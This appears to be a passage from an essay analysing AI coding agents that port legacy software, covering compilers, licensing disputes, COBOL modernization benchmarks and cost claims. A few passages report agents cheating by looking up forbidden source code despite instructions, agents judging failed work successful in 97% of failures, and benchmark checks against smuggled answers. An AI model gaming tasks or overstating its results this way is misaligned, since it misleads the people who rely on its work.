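Agents have made more progress on larger projects when people put effort into the tests. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how sixteen agents running Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a C compiler. Compilers are demanding programs, and the best ones have decades of human work behind them. The agents' compiler had about 100,000 lines of Rust and cost just under $20,000 at list prices, or about 20 cents a line, which is very close to the Bun port's cost per line of Rust.

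The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini tried. The $20,000 doesn't include the human work, much of which went into those tests and the surrounding tools.

The kernel caused trouble at first because compiling it is one enormous job. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got around this by having GCC, an established free compiler, compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files, while the new compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had handled. This let different agents work on different bugs. The method was again comparison testing, with GCC in place of the old program.

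Carlini lists several failures. The new compiler couldn't produce the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on ordinary PC processors, so it used GCC for that part. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were unreliable. The programs it compiled ran slower than those GCC compiled with all optimizations switched off. Towards the end, new features and fixes kept breaking things that already worked. The project showed that agents could write a working compiler, but few people would have had a reason to switch to it.

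Cloudflare, which runs a large network for hosting websites, had a more commercial reason to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for building them. Its customers wanted to use Next.js, but it works most smoothly on the servers of Vercel, the company that develops it. Cloudflare reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* (2026) that one engineering manager used Claude to write a replacement, called vinext, for about $1,100 in tokens. Vinext covered 94% of the functions that Next.js offers to programmers. It had more than 1,700 small tests and 380 that drive a web browser, some of them taken from the Next.js project.

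Next.js is open source, so nobody had to work without its source code. Cloudflare credits its success partly to the framework's thorough documentation and tests, and partly to how often Next.js appears in models' training data.

Cloudflare called vinext experimental and acknowledged that vinext couldn't yet generate pages in advance when building a site, a common use of Next.js. Within days, Vercel said it had found seven security flaws in vinext, two of them critical. Vercel had an obvious interest in finding them, but they do illustrate a limit of copying a framework's behaviour, since tests rarely cover everything the framework should refuse to do.

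### Clean rooms

A rebuilt program that works can still be illegal to distribute. Copyright covers the way a programmer wrote a program but not the job it does, so anyone may write a new program that does the same job, provided they don't copy the code. If the owner sues, a US court will usually ask whether the defendant had access to the original and whether the two programs are substantially similar in the parts that copyright protects.

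Companies developed clean-room work to show that the programmers who wrote a new program had no access to the original code. One team studies the original and writes a description of what it does. Lawyers check that the description contains none of the code. A second team, whose members have never seen the original, writes the new program from the description alone. Phoenix Technologies did this in the 1980s to copy the built-in software of the IBM PC, which allowed other manufacturers to sell compatible computers. The law doesn't require a clean room, but the records are good evidence that nobody copied the code. The method is expensive because it requires two teams, a lot of paperwork and lawyers.

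Agents could greatly reduce the labour cost of rebuilding a program without its source. *SpecFirst* (2026) has an agent work out a program's behaviour before any coding starts, and a second agent could then do the coding. The second agent would need a workspace that blocks access to the source, because telling it not to look isn't enough. When Yang and colleagues gave agents internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged three of the four models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original code. The judges often disagreed, so those rates are rough.

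Cutting off an agent's internet access doesn't remove what its model learned in training. Carlini describes the C compiler as a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access, but Claude had almost certainly learned from public code that included other C compilers. In a clean-room project done by people, a programmer who had read GCC's source code would normally be kept off the team writing the new code.

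It is unclear how much memorised code helps a model. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memory can't explain most of the results, though it may have helped. Yang and colleagues made agents use a different language from the original, which should make remembered code less useful. Two Claude models did noticeably worse, but three GPT models did slightly better. Vetto argues that having seen a program is far from enough to reproduce it from its behaviour.

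That may reassure someone reading a benchmark score, but it doesn't give a lawyer the evidence that a clean room provides, where the second team can swear that it never saw the original code. A company using a commercial model usually can't find out whether that code was in the model's training data.

### The chardet dispute

This question became practical in March 2026 with chardet, a small Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses so that programs can display it correctly. Mark Pilgrim wrote the original and released it under the LGPL, which lets anyone use the library but requires modified versions to stay under the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained it for over a decade, released version 7.0 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including in closed-source products. Claude had written most of the new version.

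Pilgrim objected on the project's GitHub page. He argued that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, and that calling the new version a complete rewrite made no difference because they knew the old code so well. He also argued that using a code generator gave them no extra rights.

Blanchard agreed that he knew the old code and that this wasn't a traditional clean room. But he argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure the new code isn't a copy, and that he could measure that directly. In a comparison using JPlag, a plagiarism checker that universities use for programming assignments, no file in version 7.0 was more than 1.29% similar to any file in the previous version. Blanchard had also started Claude in an empty folder and told it not to base anything on LGPL code.

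Blanchard's argument is stronger on the finished code, since knowing the old program isn't an infringement if the new one contains nothing protected from it. Pilgrim has a better case about how Blanchard produced the code. Simon Willison pointed out that Claude had very probably seen chardet in training and had consulted at least one file from the old version while it worked. A low JPlag score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can reproduce the logic of code it has learned in different wording. Whether that counts as copying would depend on how much of the logic was one programmer's creative choice and how much any library for the job would need.

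The two men's argument on GitHub did not settle the legal question. The nearest Supreme Court case is *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Java's declaring code, which names each function and specifies its inputs and outputs, so that programmers who knew Java could write software for Android phones. The court ruled 6–2 that this was fair use. The ruling helps anyone whose replacement must accept the same commands as the original, as vinext and the new chardet do. But Google had written its own code to carry out those functions, so the court had no reason to consider a model that might have learned someone else's code.

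Code written by an agent may also lack copyright protection in the US. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which left in place a lower court's ruling that a work needs a human author to have copyright. The US Copyright Office had already concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control to count as the author. People can still own the parts they write, select or arrange themselves. But if an agent wrote nearly all of a program, its owner may be unable to stop a competitor from copying it, and a licence such as MIT, which relies on copyright, may cover little of the code.

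Most owners of legacy software face less legal risk than Blanchard did. A bank that wrote its own interest program may copy it as closely as it likes, and a model is unlikely to have been trained on code the bank never published. The risk is greater when the program belongs to a supplier, because the supplier's contract may forbid reverse engineering even where copyright law allows it.

Long before coding agents existed, the British company World Programming rebuilt a statistics product from SAS Institute without the source code, by studying the manuals and running the software. In 2012 the European Union's highest court held that copyright doesn't protect what a program does, which largely cleared the company in Europe. In the US, a jury found that the company had broken the terms of its SAS licence and had obtained that licence by deception, and the courts ordered it to pay $79 million.

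## Can agents replace the COBOL systems of banks and governments?

A bank that wrote its own COBOL programs has the source code and avoids World Programming's legal problems. By late 2026, agents could also port small, self-contained COBOL programs well enough to pass most tests. But a bank's ledger is a large collection of programs that share data on a mainframe, and often nobody at the bank knows all the rules in them. To replace the ledger, agents have to handle the shared data and the mainframe as well as the COBOL code.

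### What makes COBOL hard to port

OpenAI points out in *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* that models have had less COBOL to learn from than Python or JavaScript. It also mentions business rules that survive only in the code, as the 77 rule does.

Those rules are easy to miss because of the way COBOL programs run. Programmers divide the code into named blocks called paragraphs. A line can run one paragraph and then return, run a range of paragraphs, or jump to a paragraph with GO TO, after which the program continues into whatever comes next. Suppose the 1986 interest program contains CALC-INTEREST, ADD-BONUS and WRITE-RECORD, in that order. The line "PERFORM CALC-INTEREST THRU WRITE-RECORD" runs all three, so ADD-BONUS runs for every account although no line calls it by name. Someone who searches the code for calls to ADD-BONUS will find none, and may leave it out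 of the port as dead code, losing the 77 rule.

A line-by-line translation would keep the rule, but it tends to produce what programmers call "JOBOL", COBOL written in Java's syntax. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM's translation tool tries to avoid this. The tool first proposes a new structure for the Java program. Once a programmer accepts it, a language model translates the COBOL one paragraph at a time, and the programmer reviews each result. The Java should be easier to maintain, but it is harder to compare with the original than Bun's deliberately literal Rust was.

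COBOL's handling of numbers causes subtler problems. *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL* explains that programmers declare each variable with a PICTURE clause, which sets how many characters it has. "PIC 999V99" means three digits, an implied decimal point and two more digits. If a program moves 1,234.56 into that field, COBOL keeps 234.56 and raises no error. In calculations it also drops any decimal places that don't fit, unless the programmer writes ROUNDED.

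Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, used a COBOL program to price hospice care. This line, with shortened names, comes from an extract in Rosenbaum, in *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?*:

    COMPUTE PAY-RATE ROUNDED = (98.19 * WAGE-INDEX) + 44.72

The wage index adjusts the payment for local labour costs. Suppose it is 1.5 and PAY-RATE has two decimal places. The exact answer is then:

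    98.19 × 1.5 + 44.72 = 192.005

ROUNDED raises the half cent to a full cent, so Medicare pays $192.01. Java offers several ways to round, and a common one rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit, which gives $192.00. Java's ordinary "double" numbers are another risk, because they are binary and can't represent 192.005 exactly. The stored value is slightly too low, so it may also round down to $192.00.

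Few payments land on an exact half cent, so this mistake would cost very little. Leaving out rounding altogether would take a cent off about half of all payments, or roughly $5,000 per million payments. That is still a small sum, but about half a million of those payments would be wrong, and the new system's totals would no longer match anyone else's records.

A COBOL program can produce wrong results without reporting an error. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) describes an example from tests by the agent company Factory. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction as $275 instead of $125. The mistake spread into the totals, but the program ran normally and passed 24 of its 29 tests. The agent had no sign that anything was wrong, and it moved on. When a Java program fails, it often reports the line where it stopped, which gives an agent something to work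 on.

COBOL programs also exchange data in fixed-length records, often in EBCDIC, a character encoding that IBM mainframes use. If one program writes a field a byte too short, the next program may reject the file.

Some of a system's behaviour isn't in the COBOL. On an IBM mainframe, a program called CICS manages live transactions such as cash withdrawals, while databases such as IMS and Db2 store the accounts. Scripts in Job Control Language specify which programs run overnight and which files they use. A program that calculates interest may need to start after another has posted the day's deposits, and that order may appear only in the job scheduler. Even a correct Java translation would pay interest on the wrong balances if it ran before the deposits were posted.

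### Anthropic's argument and IBM's reply

Anthropic's blog post *COBOL modernization with AI* (23 February 2026) makes the most optimistic case for agents. Anthropic argues that modernization stalled for years because understanding old code cost more than rewriting it. Owners had to pay large teams of consultants to work out how their systems fitted together. If Claude Code can do that work, the biggest cost falls, and a project that took years should take a few quarters.

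The method starts with an agent reading all the code and tracing how data moves through it, including easily missed links such as a file used by two programs that never call each other. The agent then suggests which parts to port first. The bank's engineers choose the order, design the new system and decide whether the agent's proposed tests are good enough. Agents translate one component at a time, and the old and new code run side by side during the change.

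This procedure is sensible and leaves people with plenty of work. The claim about cost is weaker. Anthropic doesn't break down the costs of a real project to show that understanding the old code was the most expensive step, and the IRS's experience suggests otherwise, since it was still testing its port six years after it had a method for converting the code. Testing does depend on understanding, because somebody has to decide what each mismatch means. An agent that explained the old code well could speed up those decisions, but it wouldn't remove the months of parallel running.

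IBM's market value fell by $40 billion after the post, according to Rosenbaum, and the company responded the same day. In *Lost in Translation*, Thomas (2026), who heads IBM's software business, argues that translating a program's language doesn't replace the platform it runs on. Thomas says the real work is redesigning how the system stores data, replacing the software that runs the programs, and keeping transactions correct. The new system also has to match the old one's speed, security and ability to recover from faults. IBM says one of its mainframes can process 25 billion encrypted transactions a day, and translating the COBOL doesn't give another machine that capacity.

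IBM sells the mainframes, so it would like customers to keep them. It also sells the translation tool that Froimovich and colleagues tested, which can turn COBOL into Java that still runs on a mainframe. If an owner's problem is that nobody can read the COBOL, translation may solve most of it, and the owner can keep the machine. Thomas's objection applies fully to an owner who wants to stop paying for the mainframe. But Thomas also estimates that about 40% of COBOL already runs on Windows, Linux and other ordinary systems, where there is no mainframe to replace.

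The customers that Thomas names are also better evidence for Anthropic's argument than for IBM's. Royal Bank of Canada used IBM's AI tool to map the structure and dependencies of its core applications. The National Organization for Social Insurance used it to find superfluous COBOL, and cut the time for that job from about eight hours to half an hour. In both cases, AI made old code quicker to understand. ANZ Bank used modern development tools to reduce manual work by 60%. Thomas doesn't say that any of the three has moved a system off COBOL.

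### Swimm's test on two Medicare programs

Anthropic's argument fails if the agent's account of the old code is wrong or incomplete. Swimm, a company that analyses legacy software, tested this on two COBOL programs that calculated Medicare payments, one for hospice care (4,692 lines) and one for outpatient care (18,835 lines). Rosenbaum, Swimm's chief technology officer, says the team first deleted the programs' extensive comments, because companies' own code rarely comes with good explanations. The team then asked Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, to extract every business rule. It did this three times for each program, starting afresh each time, with instructions of about 800 words that the team had refined over several attempts.

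The agent's reports mentioned between 69% and 86% of the COBOL paragraphs in the hospice program, but only between 24% and 35% of those in the outpatient program. A paragraph counted as mentioned if its name appeared anywhere in the reports, so the share the agent properly explained must have been lower. One 70-line paragraph in the outpatient program determines whether Medicare pays a claim and limits what the patient owes. The agent extracted no rules from it in any of the three runs.

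The Swimm team also checked 280 rules from the best run on the hospice program. Twenty had descriptions too vague to use, such as "Sum, move, zero". Seven pointed to the wrong place or year, and eleven left out a condition. If no rule had more than one of these problems, about 14% of the rules were flawed.

One of the missing conditions applies to the payment formula above. The COBOL uses that formula only when a claim has more than zero and fewer than 32 units of care. Claude's description included the upper limit but not the lower one. A programmer who relied on that description would write a system that paid claims with no units of care.

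The three runs on the outpatient program also produced different lists, ranging from 140 to 226 rules. The longest list had the most errors. It gave nine wrong dollar amounts, including $3,325 for a 2017 threshold that should have been $3,825. A reviewer who didn't look at the code would have no reason to doubt a number like that.

Swimm has a commercial reason to publish these results. It favours a rival approach in which conventional software first lists every paragraph and every route through the program, and a language model only puts the findings into readable English. Rosenbaum gives no score for that approach on the same two programs. The tested model is also old, as Anthropic has since released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5.

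Rosenbaum argues that a newer prompt wouldn't help, because an agent chooses what to read next and can't know what it has missed. This is a fair description of a single agent that chooses its own files, and Claude Code used only about 70 commands per run. But a script can choose what the agents read. Sumner's loops gave them every Zig file in Bun, and a short script could list the paragraphs in a COBOL program and hand them out in the same way. This would solve most of the coverage problem and use some of the conventional analysis that Swimm recommends.

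The missing conditions worry me more, because the agent had read the code that contained them. Still, Swimm tested written descriptions, not Java programs. An agent porting a COBOL paragraph has the code in front of it and may translate a condition it would have left out of a summary. If it drops the condition, comparison testing will reveal the mistake only if the test data include a claim with zero units.

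### How much better agents became in 2026

In April, Tchourakov and colleagues published a broader measurement, Factory's *Legacy Bench* (2026). It has hundreds of tasks in old languages, nearly half of them in COBOL. Agents have to fix bugs, write new functions or port code, and hidden tests check the result. The 12 combinations of agent and model solved between 16.9% and 42.5% of the tasks. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the pairing that Swimm tested, solved 33%.

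COBOL was the hardest part of the benchmark. GPT-5.3 Codex did best, solving 34.8% of the COBOL tasks, while Opus 4.6 solved 18.1%. Agents rarely succeeded in porting COBOL to Java, Rust or C++, but they ported Fortran, an old language for scientific computing, to C++ much more often. In 97% of failures across the whole benchmark, the agent had judged its work successful. Factory sells its own agent, which took first place, so its comparison between agents deserves more caution than its COBOL results.

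By October the published scores were much higher. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests models on 40 programs. Thirty are command-line programs in modern languages, and the model must port each one to four other languages. The other ten are COBOL programs, which it must port to Java. Some of these are open source, and Vals AI built others to imitate business systems, with overnight jobs, terminal screens and stored data. The model can read the original code but has no access to the internet or the tests. A separate checker gives zero to any entry that hides the original program inside the new one or stores the expected answers.

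Claude Sonnet 5.5 led on 29 October, passing 69.8% of the hidden tests at an average cost of $46. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 65.1% for $6.51. The COBOL programs make up a quarter of the overall score, so it is possible to work out their part from the score on the modern programs. For Sonnet 5.5:

    0.75 × 69.8 + 0.25 × COBOL score = 69.83
    COBOL score ≈ 70%

The same calculation gives almost exactly 70% for more than 20 models, and no model does better. Some of these models passed fewer than 40% of the tests on the modern programs. Several others score almost exactly 60%. The most likely explanation is that most models got each COBOL program either completely right or completely wrong, and that every model failed the same three of the ten. Those three may have been very difficult, or their tests may have been faulty. Vals AI has since replaced this version with version 1.1, which has revised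 tests and uses a different agent program to run the models.

If that reading is correct, even fairly cheap models could port seven of the ten COBOL programs perfectly. Among the modern programs, Vals AI found that only one model, Claude Fable 5, ported any perfectly, and it managed 6 out of 120. COBOL is hardly easier for a model than Python, so the COBOL programs were probably simpler, or their tests less thorough.

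OpenAI announced two tests of its own on 19 October. One measures whether a model can port a COBOL program to another language while preserving its behaviour. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97.9% on this test, according to press reports. It gets about 70% on Vals AI's COBOL programs by the calculation above. The two results would be consistent if GPT-6.1 Sol ports most small programs almost perfectly and Vals AI's three exceptions are unusual.

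In OpenAI's other test, MultiLangBench, a model has to build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages. The engine must be compatible with SQLite, a small database that runs on most phones. GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4% of the tests on average (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*). MultiLangBench involves no porting, so it is better evidence that agents can write and maintain COBOL than that they can replace it. An average over 20 languages could also hide a poor result in one of them. And SQLite's code and manuals are public, so the models had probably learned a lot about it in training.

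The 35% from April and the 98% from October are not directly comparable, because the programs and the scoring were different. Factory counted the payroll task as a failure although the program passed 24 of its 29 tests, while Vals AI's method would have given it 83%. Models did improve a great deal over those six months. On the modern programs in Vals AI's test, Opus 4.7 passed 35% and Opus 5.5 passed 66%.

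### From a test program to a live bank

Even 97.9% would be a poor result for a ledger. If the figure is the share of tests passed, about one test in 48 failed, and the score doesn't show whether a failure affects an unused report or every account with an overdraft.

Small error rates also add up in a large system. Froimovich and colleagues give the example of a program with ten paragraphs, each with a 90% chance of being translated correctly. The whole program has only about a one in three chance of being right. With 5,000 paragraphs and a 99.9% chance for each, the odds fall below 1%. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody fixes them, so it describes the first draft, not the finished port. Still, a bank must expect errors and have some way to find them.

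The benchmarks come with tests, but a bank usually has to write its own. It can't replace testing with mathematical proof either, because no general procedure can determine whether any two programs always behave alike. Froimovich and colleagues tried using language models to judge translations, but warn that the models often lack the necessary knowledge of mainframe software such as CICS. Factory's tasks only approximate CICS, IMS and job scripts, so a good score on them is weak evidence that an agent can handle the parts of the system that Thomas considers hardest.

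How much this matters depends on the kind of program. Cognition (2026), another company that sells coding agents, says that batch jobs make up 30% to 50% of COBOL migrations. Batch jobs, such as the interest program, run on a schedule and take one file and produce another. They suit comparison testing because every night's run supplies real inputs and outputs. An agent that can check its Java against these gets the feedback that COBOL otherwise lacks.

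Live transactions are harder to test. Suppose two people each try to withdraw $100 at the same moment from a joint account that holds $150. The old system makes one withdrawal wait for the other, so the bank pays only once. A new system might check the balance for both withdrawals before updating it, and pay twice. The bank won't catch this error if it tests the new system by replaying yesterday's withdrawals one after another. In April, Cognition said that agents couldn't yet migrate such systems on their own, although they could help programmers navigate the code.

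A correct port can also be too slow to use. The IRS's new Java programs ran too slowly at first. Neither Vals AI nor Factory includes speed in its pass rate.

A bank or government agency can port its batch jobs first and leave its live ledger in COBOL, which would follow Anthropic's advice to begin with a component that has clear boundaries. It would then have fewer COBOL programs to maintain, but it would still need the mainframe and, for a while, people who understand both COBOL and the new language.

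### Finished migrations

The agency that runs Medicare finished converting its payment programs from COBOL to Java in January 2022, according to Rosenbaum, before coding agents were available. But these programs calculate the payment for a claim and pass the result on, so replacing them is closer to porting a batch job than to replacing a bank's ledger.

No comparable case supports the claims that companies made for AI in February 2026. Anthropic names no bank, insurer or agency that had used Claude to move a live COBOL system and then turned the old one off, and Thomas names none that had done so with IBM's tool. Anthropic had a strong reason to mention such a customer, so there were probably few at the time, if any. This is weaker evidence about the situation in December. Even if the work takes quarters instead of years, as Anthropic claims, a large institution that started in February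 might still be running its old and new systems side by side.

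## How much time and money have AI ports saved?

The published figures on savings come mainly from software companies that ported their own, fairly recent programs. In the best cases, companies spent between $100,000 and $200,000 on AI for work that the people in charge think would have taken a team a year or more. The saving is smaller but still large when staff time is included. Surveys of whole modernization programmes report a much smaller fall in costs, and AI was probably not the main cause.

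### GitHub's Copilot runtime

In 2026 GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, ported the runtime of its coding agent, Copilot, from TypeScript to Rust. The runtime manages sessions, tools and calls to language models. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who drove the port, argues that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents (*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, 2026). The newsletter article *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), citing Toub's account, reports that the port produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, for around $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of Toub's own time. Toub estimates that without agents the port would have taken a whole team a year or two.

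Sumner replaced all of Bun at once, but Toub replaced the runtime one component at a time, in the version that GitHub was already shipping. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the finished Rust parts worked alongside the remaining TypeScript through N-API, a standard way for JavaScript programs to call code written in other languages. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, counts 128 separate changes and says GitHub's existing end-to-end tests ran against the new code throughout. For one component, 15 agent sessions worked on separate branches, each with its own copy of the files, so they couldn't overwrite one another's work as Bun's agents had.

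GitHub published 135 releases during the port, and the rest of the team kept adding features, so the port delayed little other work. Bun's users, by contrast, waited 100 days between stable releases.

In its publicity, GitHub credited "just one engineer and a team of agents" with the migration. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true in a narrow sense. Toub's teammates reviewed the changes and connected the runtime to the other programming languages customers use, but the $120,000 and Toub's three weeks don't include their hours. Jovanović also points out that no person read all 800,000 lines.

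### A Fortran program with no tests

GitHub had tests, and the people who worked on the runtime were still there. The French AI company Mistral took on a program closer to legacy software, which simulates an underground reservoir for a European energy operator. The program had 40,000 lines of Fortran 77, no test suite, and documentation scattered across old PDFs and comments, according to Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (September 2026). Fortran 77 programs often keep their data in blocks of memory that any part of the program can change. If a programmer misspells a variable's name, Fortran creates a new variable without warning.

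Mistral's team first built a way to compare the Fortran program with the C++ version. Agents added lines to the Fortran code that recorded the program's state at points the client's engineers considered critical. In one run the variable for gas density held 42.71834, so the C++ version had to produce the same value at the same point. Applying comparison testing inside the program, as well as to its final output, makes it easier to find where a mistake began. More than a hundred agents then documented the code, starting with the routines that call no others.

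Mistral took three attempts to translate the Fortran code. In the first, it gave each routine to its own agent and let the agents work independently for a week. The resulting C++ worked but kept the Fortran's structure, including its shared memory and jumps. In the second, agents planned, wrote, tested and reviewed each module together. The code was much better, but the agents would get stuck on a bug with nobody available to help. The third attempt kept the coding, testing and reviewing agents and put a person in charge of them, one module at a time.

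Counting only the cost of the third attempt would leave out most of the cost of what Mistral learned from the first two. Mistral sells both models and help with such projects, but it does describe the attempts it abandoned, which few companies do.

### Seventy per cent for $50

Iago Alves maintains a 20-year-old system that Brazilian shopping malls use to manage their business. It is written in Visual Basic 6, a language that Microsoft discontinued in 2008. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), Alves, Politowski and Montandon had Claude Code port 12 of the system's features, about 36,000 lines in all, to the newer language C#. The agent got one prompt per feature, with written instructions and the old code, and no human feedback. It finished all 12 in a total of 59 minutes, for $50.29.

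Before the test, Alves had gone through the old code by hand and listed 331 rules and database operations that the new version would need. The agent reproduced 70% of them. It reproduced 92% of those in the simple features, such as a screen for managing product brands, but 47% of those in the two most complex features.

Only six of the 100 failures were things the agent had written incorrectly; the other 94 were things it had left out. In the old system, for example, a large purchase request may go to managers by email and wait for their approval. The new version saved the request without notifying anyone. The agent had the old code for these steps in its folder but didn't port it, much as Claude Code had skipped whole paragraphs of the Medicare programs.

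The $50 therefore paid for an incomplete draft. If an engineer paid $150 an hour needed one hour to repair each failure, the repairs would cost $15,000, about 300 times the AI bill. A Brazilian engineer would cost less, but repairs would still make up most of the total cost. The engineer would also have to know what was missing, which Alves knew only because of the list.

Bun's port cost 31 cents per original line, while the port by Alves and colleagues cost 0.14 cents, about 220 times less. The comparison is rough because the models and languages differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the reviews, repeated corrections and test runs that Sumner paid for and Alves and colleagues deliberately left out. A very low AI bill may therefore just mean that nobody has checked the code yet. Alves and colleagues expect that feedback between attempts would have improved their result.

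### The cases side by side

Willison (2026) quotes a developer of Ladybird, a web browser, who used agents to port part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust in about two weeks. The developer gave the agents hundreds of small prompts and required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The developer said the same work would have taken "multiple months" by hand. Ladybird doesn't sell AI, so its developer had less reason than most to exaggerate the savings.

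*How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic's Labs team, ported an internal tool from Python to TypeScript "over a weekend". Krieger ran the whole port three times and threw away the first two results. Agents then tested and fixed the program over four successive nights, so the weekend figure leaves out at least some of the checking.

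The third is the least certain. The software author Martin Fowler attended a retreat where participants could speak anonymously. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports that one group had written a Rust program that behaves like GNU COBOL, a free COBOL compiler, in three days. Fowler doesn't say how many people worked on it, what it cost or how many tests it passed, and doesn't know how good GNU COBOL's own tests are. Even if it works perfectly, a COBOL compiler lets an owner run old programs on other machines but doesn't port the programs themselves.

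The table below also includes the two reimplementations from earlier in 2026. Empty cells mark missing figures.

| Program | Size and languages | Calendar time | Human time | AI bill | By-hand estimate | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust | 11 days | | $165,000 | 3 engineers, 1 year | Sumner, who works for Anthropic |
| Copilot runtime | TypeScript to over 800,000 lines of Rust | 14.5 weeks | 3 weeks for the lead engineer, plus teammates | $120,000 | a team, 1 to 2 years | Toub, who works for Microsoft |
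| Ladybird's JavaScript engine (part) | C++ to 25,000 lines of Rust | 2 weeks | one developer | | multiple months | the developer |
| Anthropic's internal tool | Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript | a weekend, plus later testing | | 27 million tokens for the main part | | Anthropic |
| Reservoir simulator | 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++ | | | | | Mistral |
| Mall management (12 features, 70% complete) | 36,000 lines of Visual Basic 6 to C# | 59 minutes | | $50 | | Alves and colleagues |
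| GNU COBOL clone | 70,000 lines of Rust | 3 days | | | | Fowler, second-hand |
| C compiler | 100,000 lines of Rust | 2 weeks | | just under $20,000 | | Carlini, who works for Anthropic |
| Vinext | replacement for Next.js | 1 week | one engineering manager | $1,100 | | Cloudflare |

Only three of the nine rows have an estimate for doing the work by hand, and only GitHub's includes how long anyone worked. Calculating a saving requires both figures. Line counts are also a poor guide to the amount of work. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes a model's translation of 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python.

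The table also doesn't include any ports that their owners gave up on. Anthropic says that the worst outcome is now to delete the work and try again, but companies rarely publish accounts of work they have deleted. Five of the nine accounts come from people whose employers sell AI models or coding agents. Their figures may still be accurate, but those companies are the least likely to publicise a port that cost more than it saved.

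### How reliable are by-hand estimates?

Asana, which makes project-management software, and Airbnb both used models to move thousands of automated tests from an old testing library, Enzyme, to a newer one. Neither job was a port, because the tests stayed in the same language, but both companies estimated the work the way many porting teams do.

OpenAI advertised Asana's project as five years of engineering work done in two weeks, for about $12,000 instead of $6 million. Gergely asked Asana where the $6 million came from. Staff had made a generous guess at the time needed for one file, multiplied it by the remaining 3,000 or so files, added time for cleanup, and multiplied the total by an engineer's hourly pay. The five years was how long the project would have taken at its existing pace as a low priority, not how long a team would have worked on it full time.

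The $6 million is equal to four engineers at $300,000 a year for five years. Airbnb put its own job at 1.5 engineer-years for 3,500 files. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the two estimates come to:

    Asana:   20 × 2,000 hours / 3,000 files ≈ 13 hours per file
    Airbnb:  1.5 × 2,000 hours / 3,500 files ≈ 51 minutes per file

Asana's files may have been harder to move, but probably not fifteen times harder. Gergely thinks the $6 million figure is too high, partly because engineers get faster as they move more files by hand.

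Estimates for the same kind of port also vary within one company. Anthropic says, without giving a source, that a million-line port used to cost $3 million to $4 million over four years. The Bun port was about that size, and Sumner's estimate for it comes to $900,000 at the same rate of pay as Asana's. Anthropic could claim a saving of $735,000 or of more than $3 million on that port, depending on which estimate it used.

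Estimates for porting code by hand can also be too low. The software company Sentry converted 95,000 lines of JavaScript to TypeScript before agents existed. The work took a year and a half and involved about ten engineers, and Gergely puts the cost at $2 million to $4 million. That is at least $21 a line, compared with less than $2 a line in Sumner's estimate for Bun. The IRS needed nine years for about 200,000 lines. Engineers usually don't allow for the interruptions, staff changes and surprises that happen in real ports. If Sumner didn't either, the Bun port may have saved more than reported.

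An older, widely quoted claim has the same weakness. In August 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company's coding assistant had saved 4,500 developer-years by upgrading Amazon's own programs to newer versions of Java. He said an upgrade typically took 50 developer-days by hand and now took a few hours. Amazon had certainly automated a lot of dull work, but the size of the saving depends almost entirely on the 50-day figure. At 240 working days a year, the claim amounts to about 21,600 upgrades. If each had really taken ten days by hand, the saving would be about 900 developer-years.

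Google's early results were more modest. *Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google* (2025) covers 39 migrations of the company's own code that three developers carried out over twelve months. A model generated about three quarters of the code changes, and the developers estimated that they spent half as much time as on earlier migrations. They had done such migrations by hand before, which gave them a basis for the estimate. The migrations were changes within existing programs, made with models much weaker than those of 2026.

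### GitHub's port with the staff included

The GitHub case discloses enough to attempt a fuller account. The missing item is the time that Toub's teammates spent on reviews, builds and connections to other languages. Suppose each of the 128 changes took them one working day in total. The average change added more than 6,000 lines, so a day is not generous. At $300,000 a year and 240 working days, the costs are:

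    Tokens:                                  $120,000
    Toub, three weeks:                        $17,000
    Teammates, 128 days (assumed):           $160,000
    Total:                                   $297,000

Toub doesn't say how many people would have done the port by hand. A team of five would have cost $1.5 million for one year or $3 million for two. That is 12 to 25 times the cost of the tokens alone, and 5 to 10 times the cost of tokens and staff together. If the teammates spent two days on each change, the second figure falls to 3 to 7 times.

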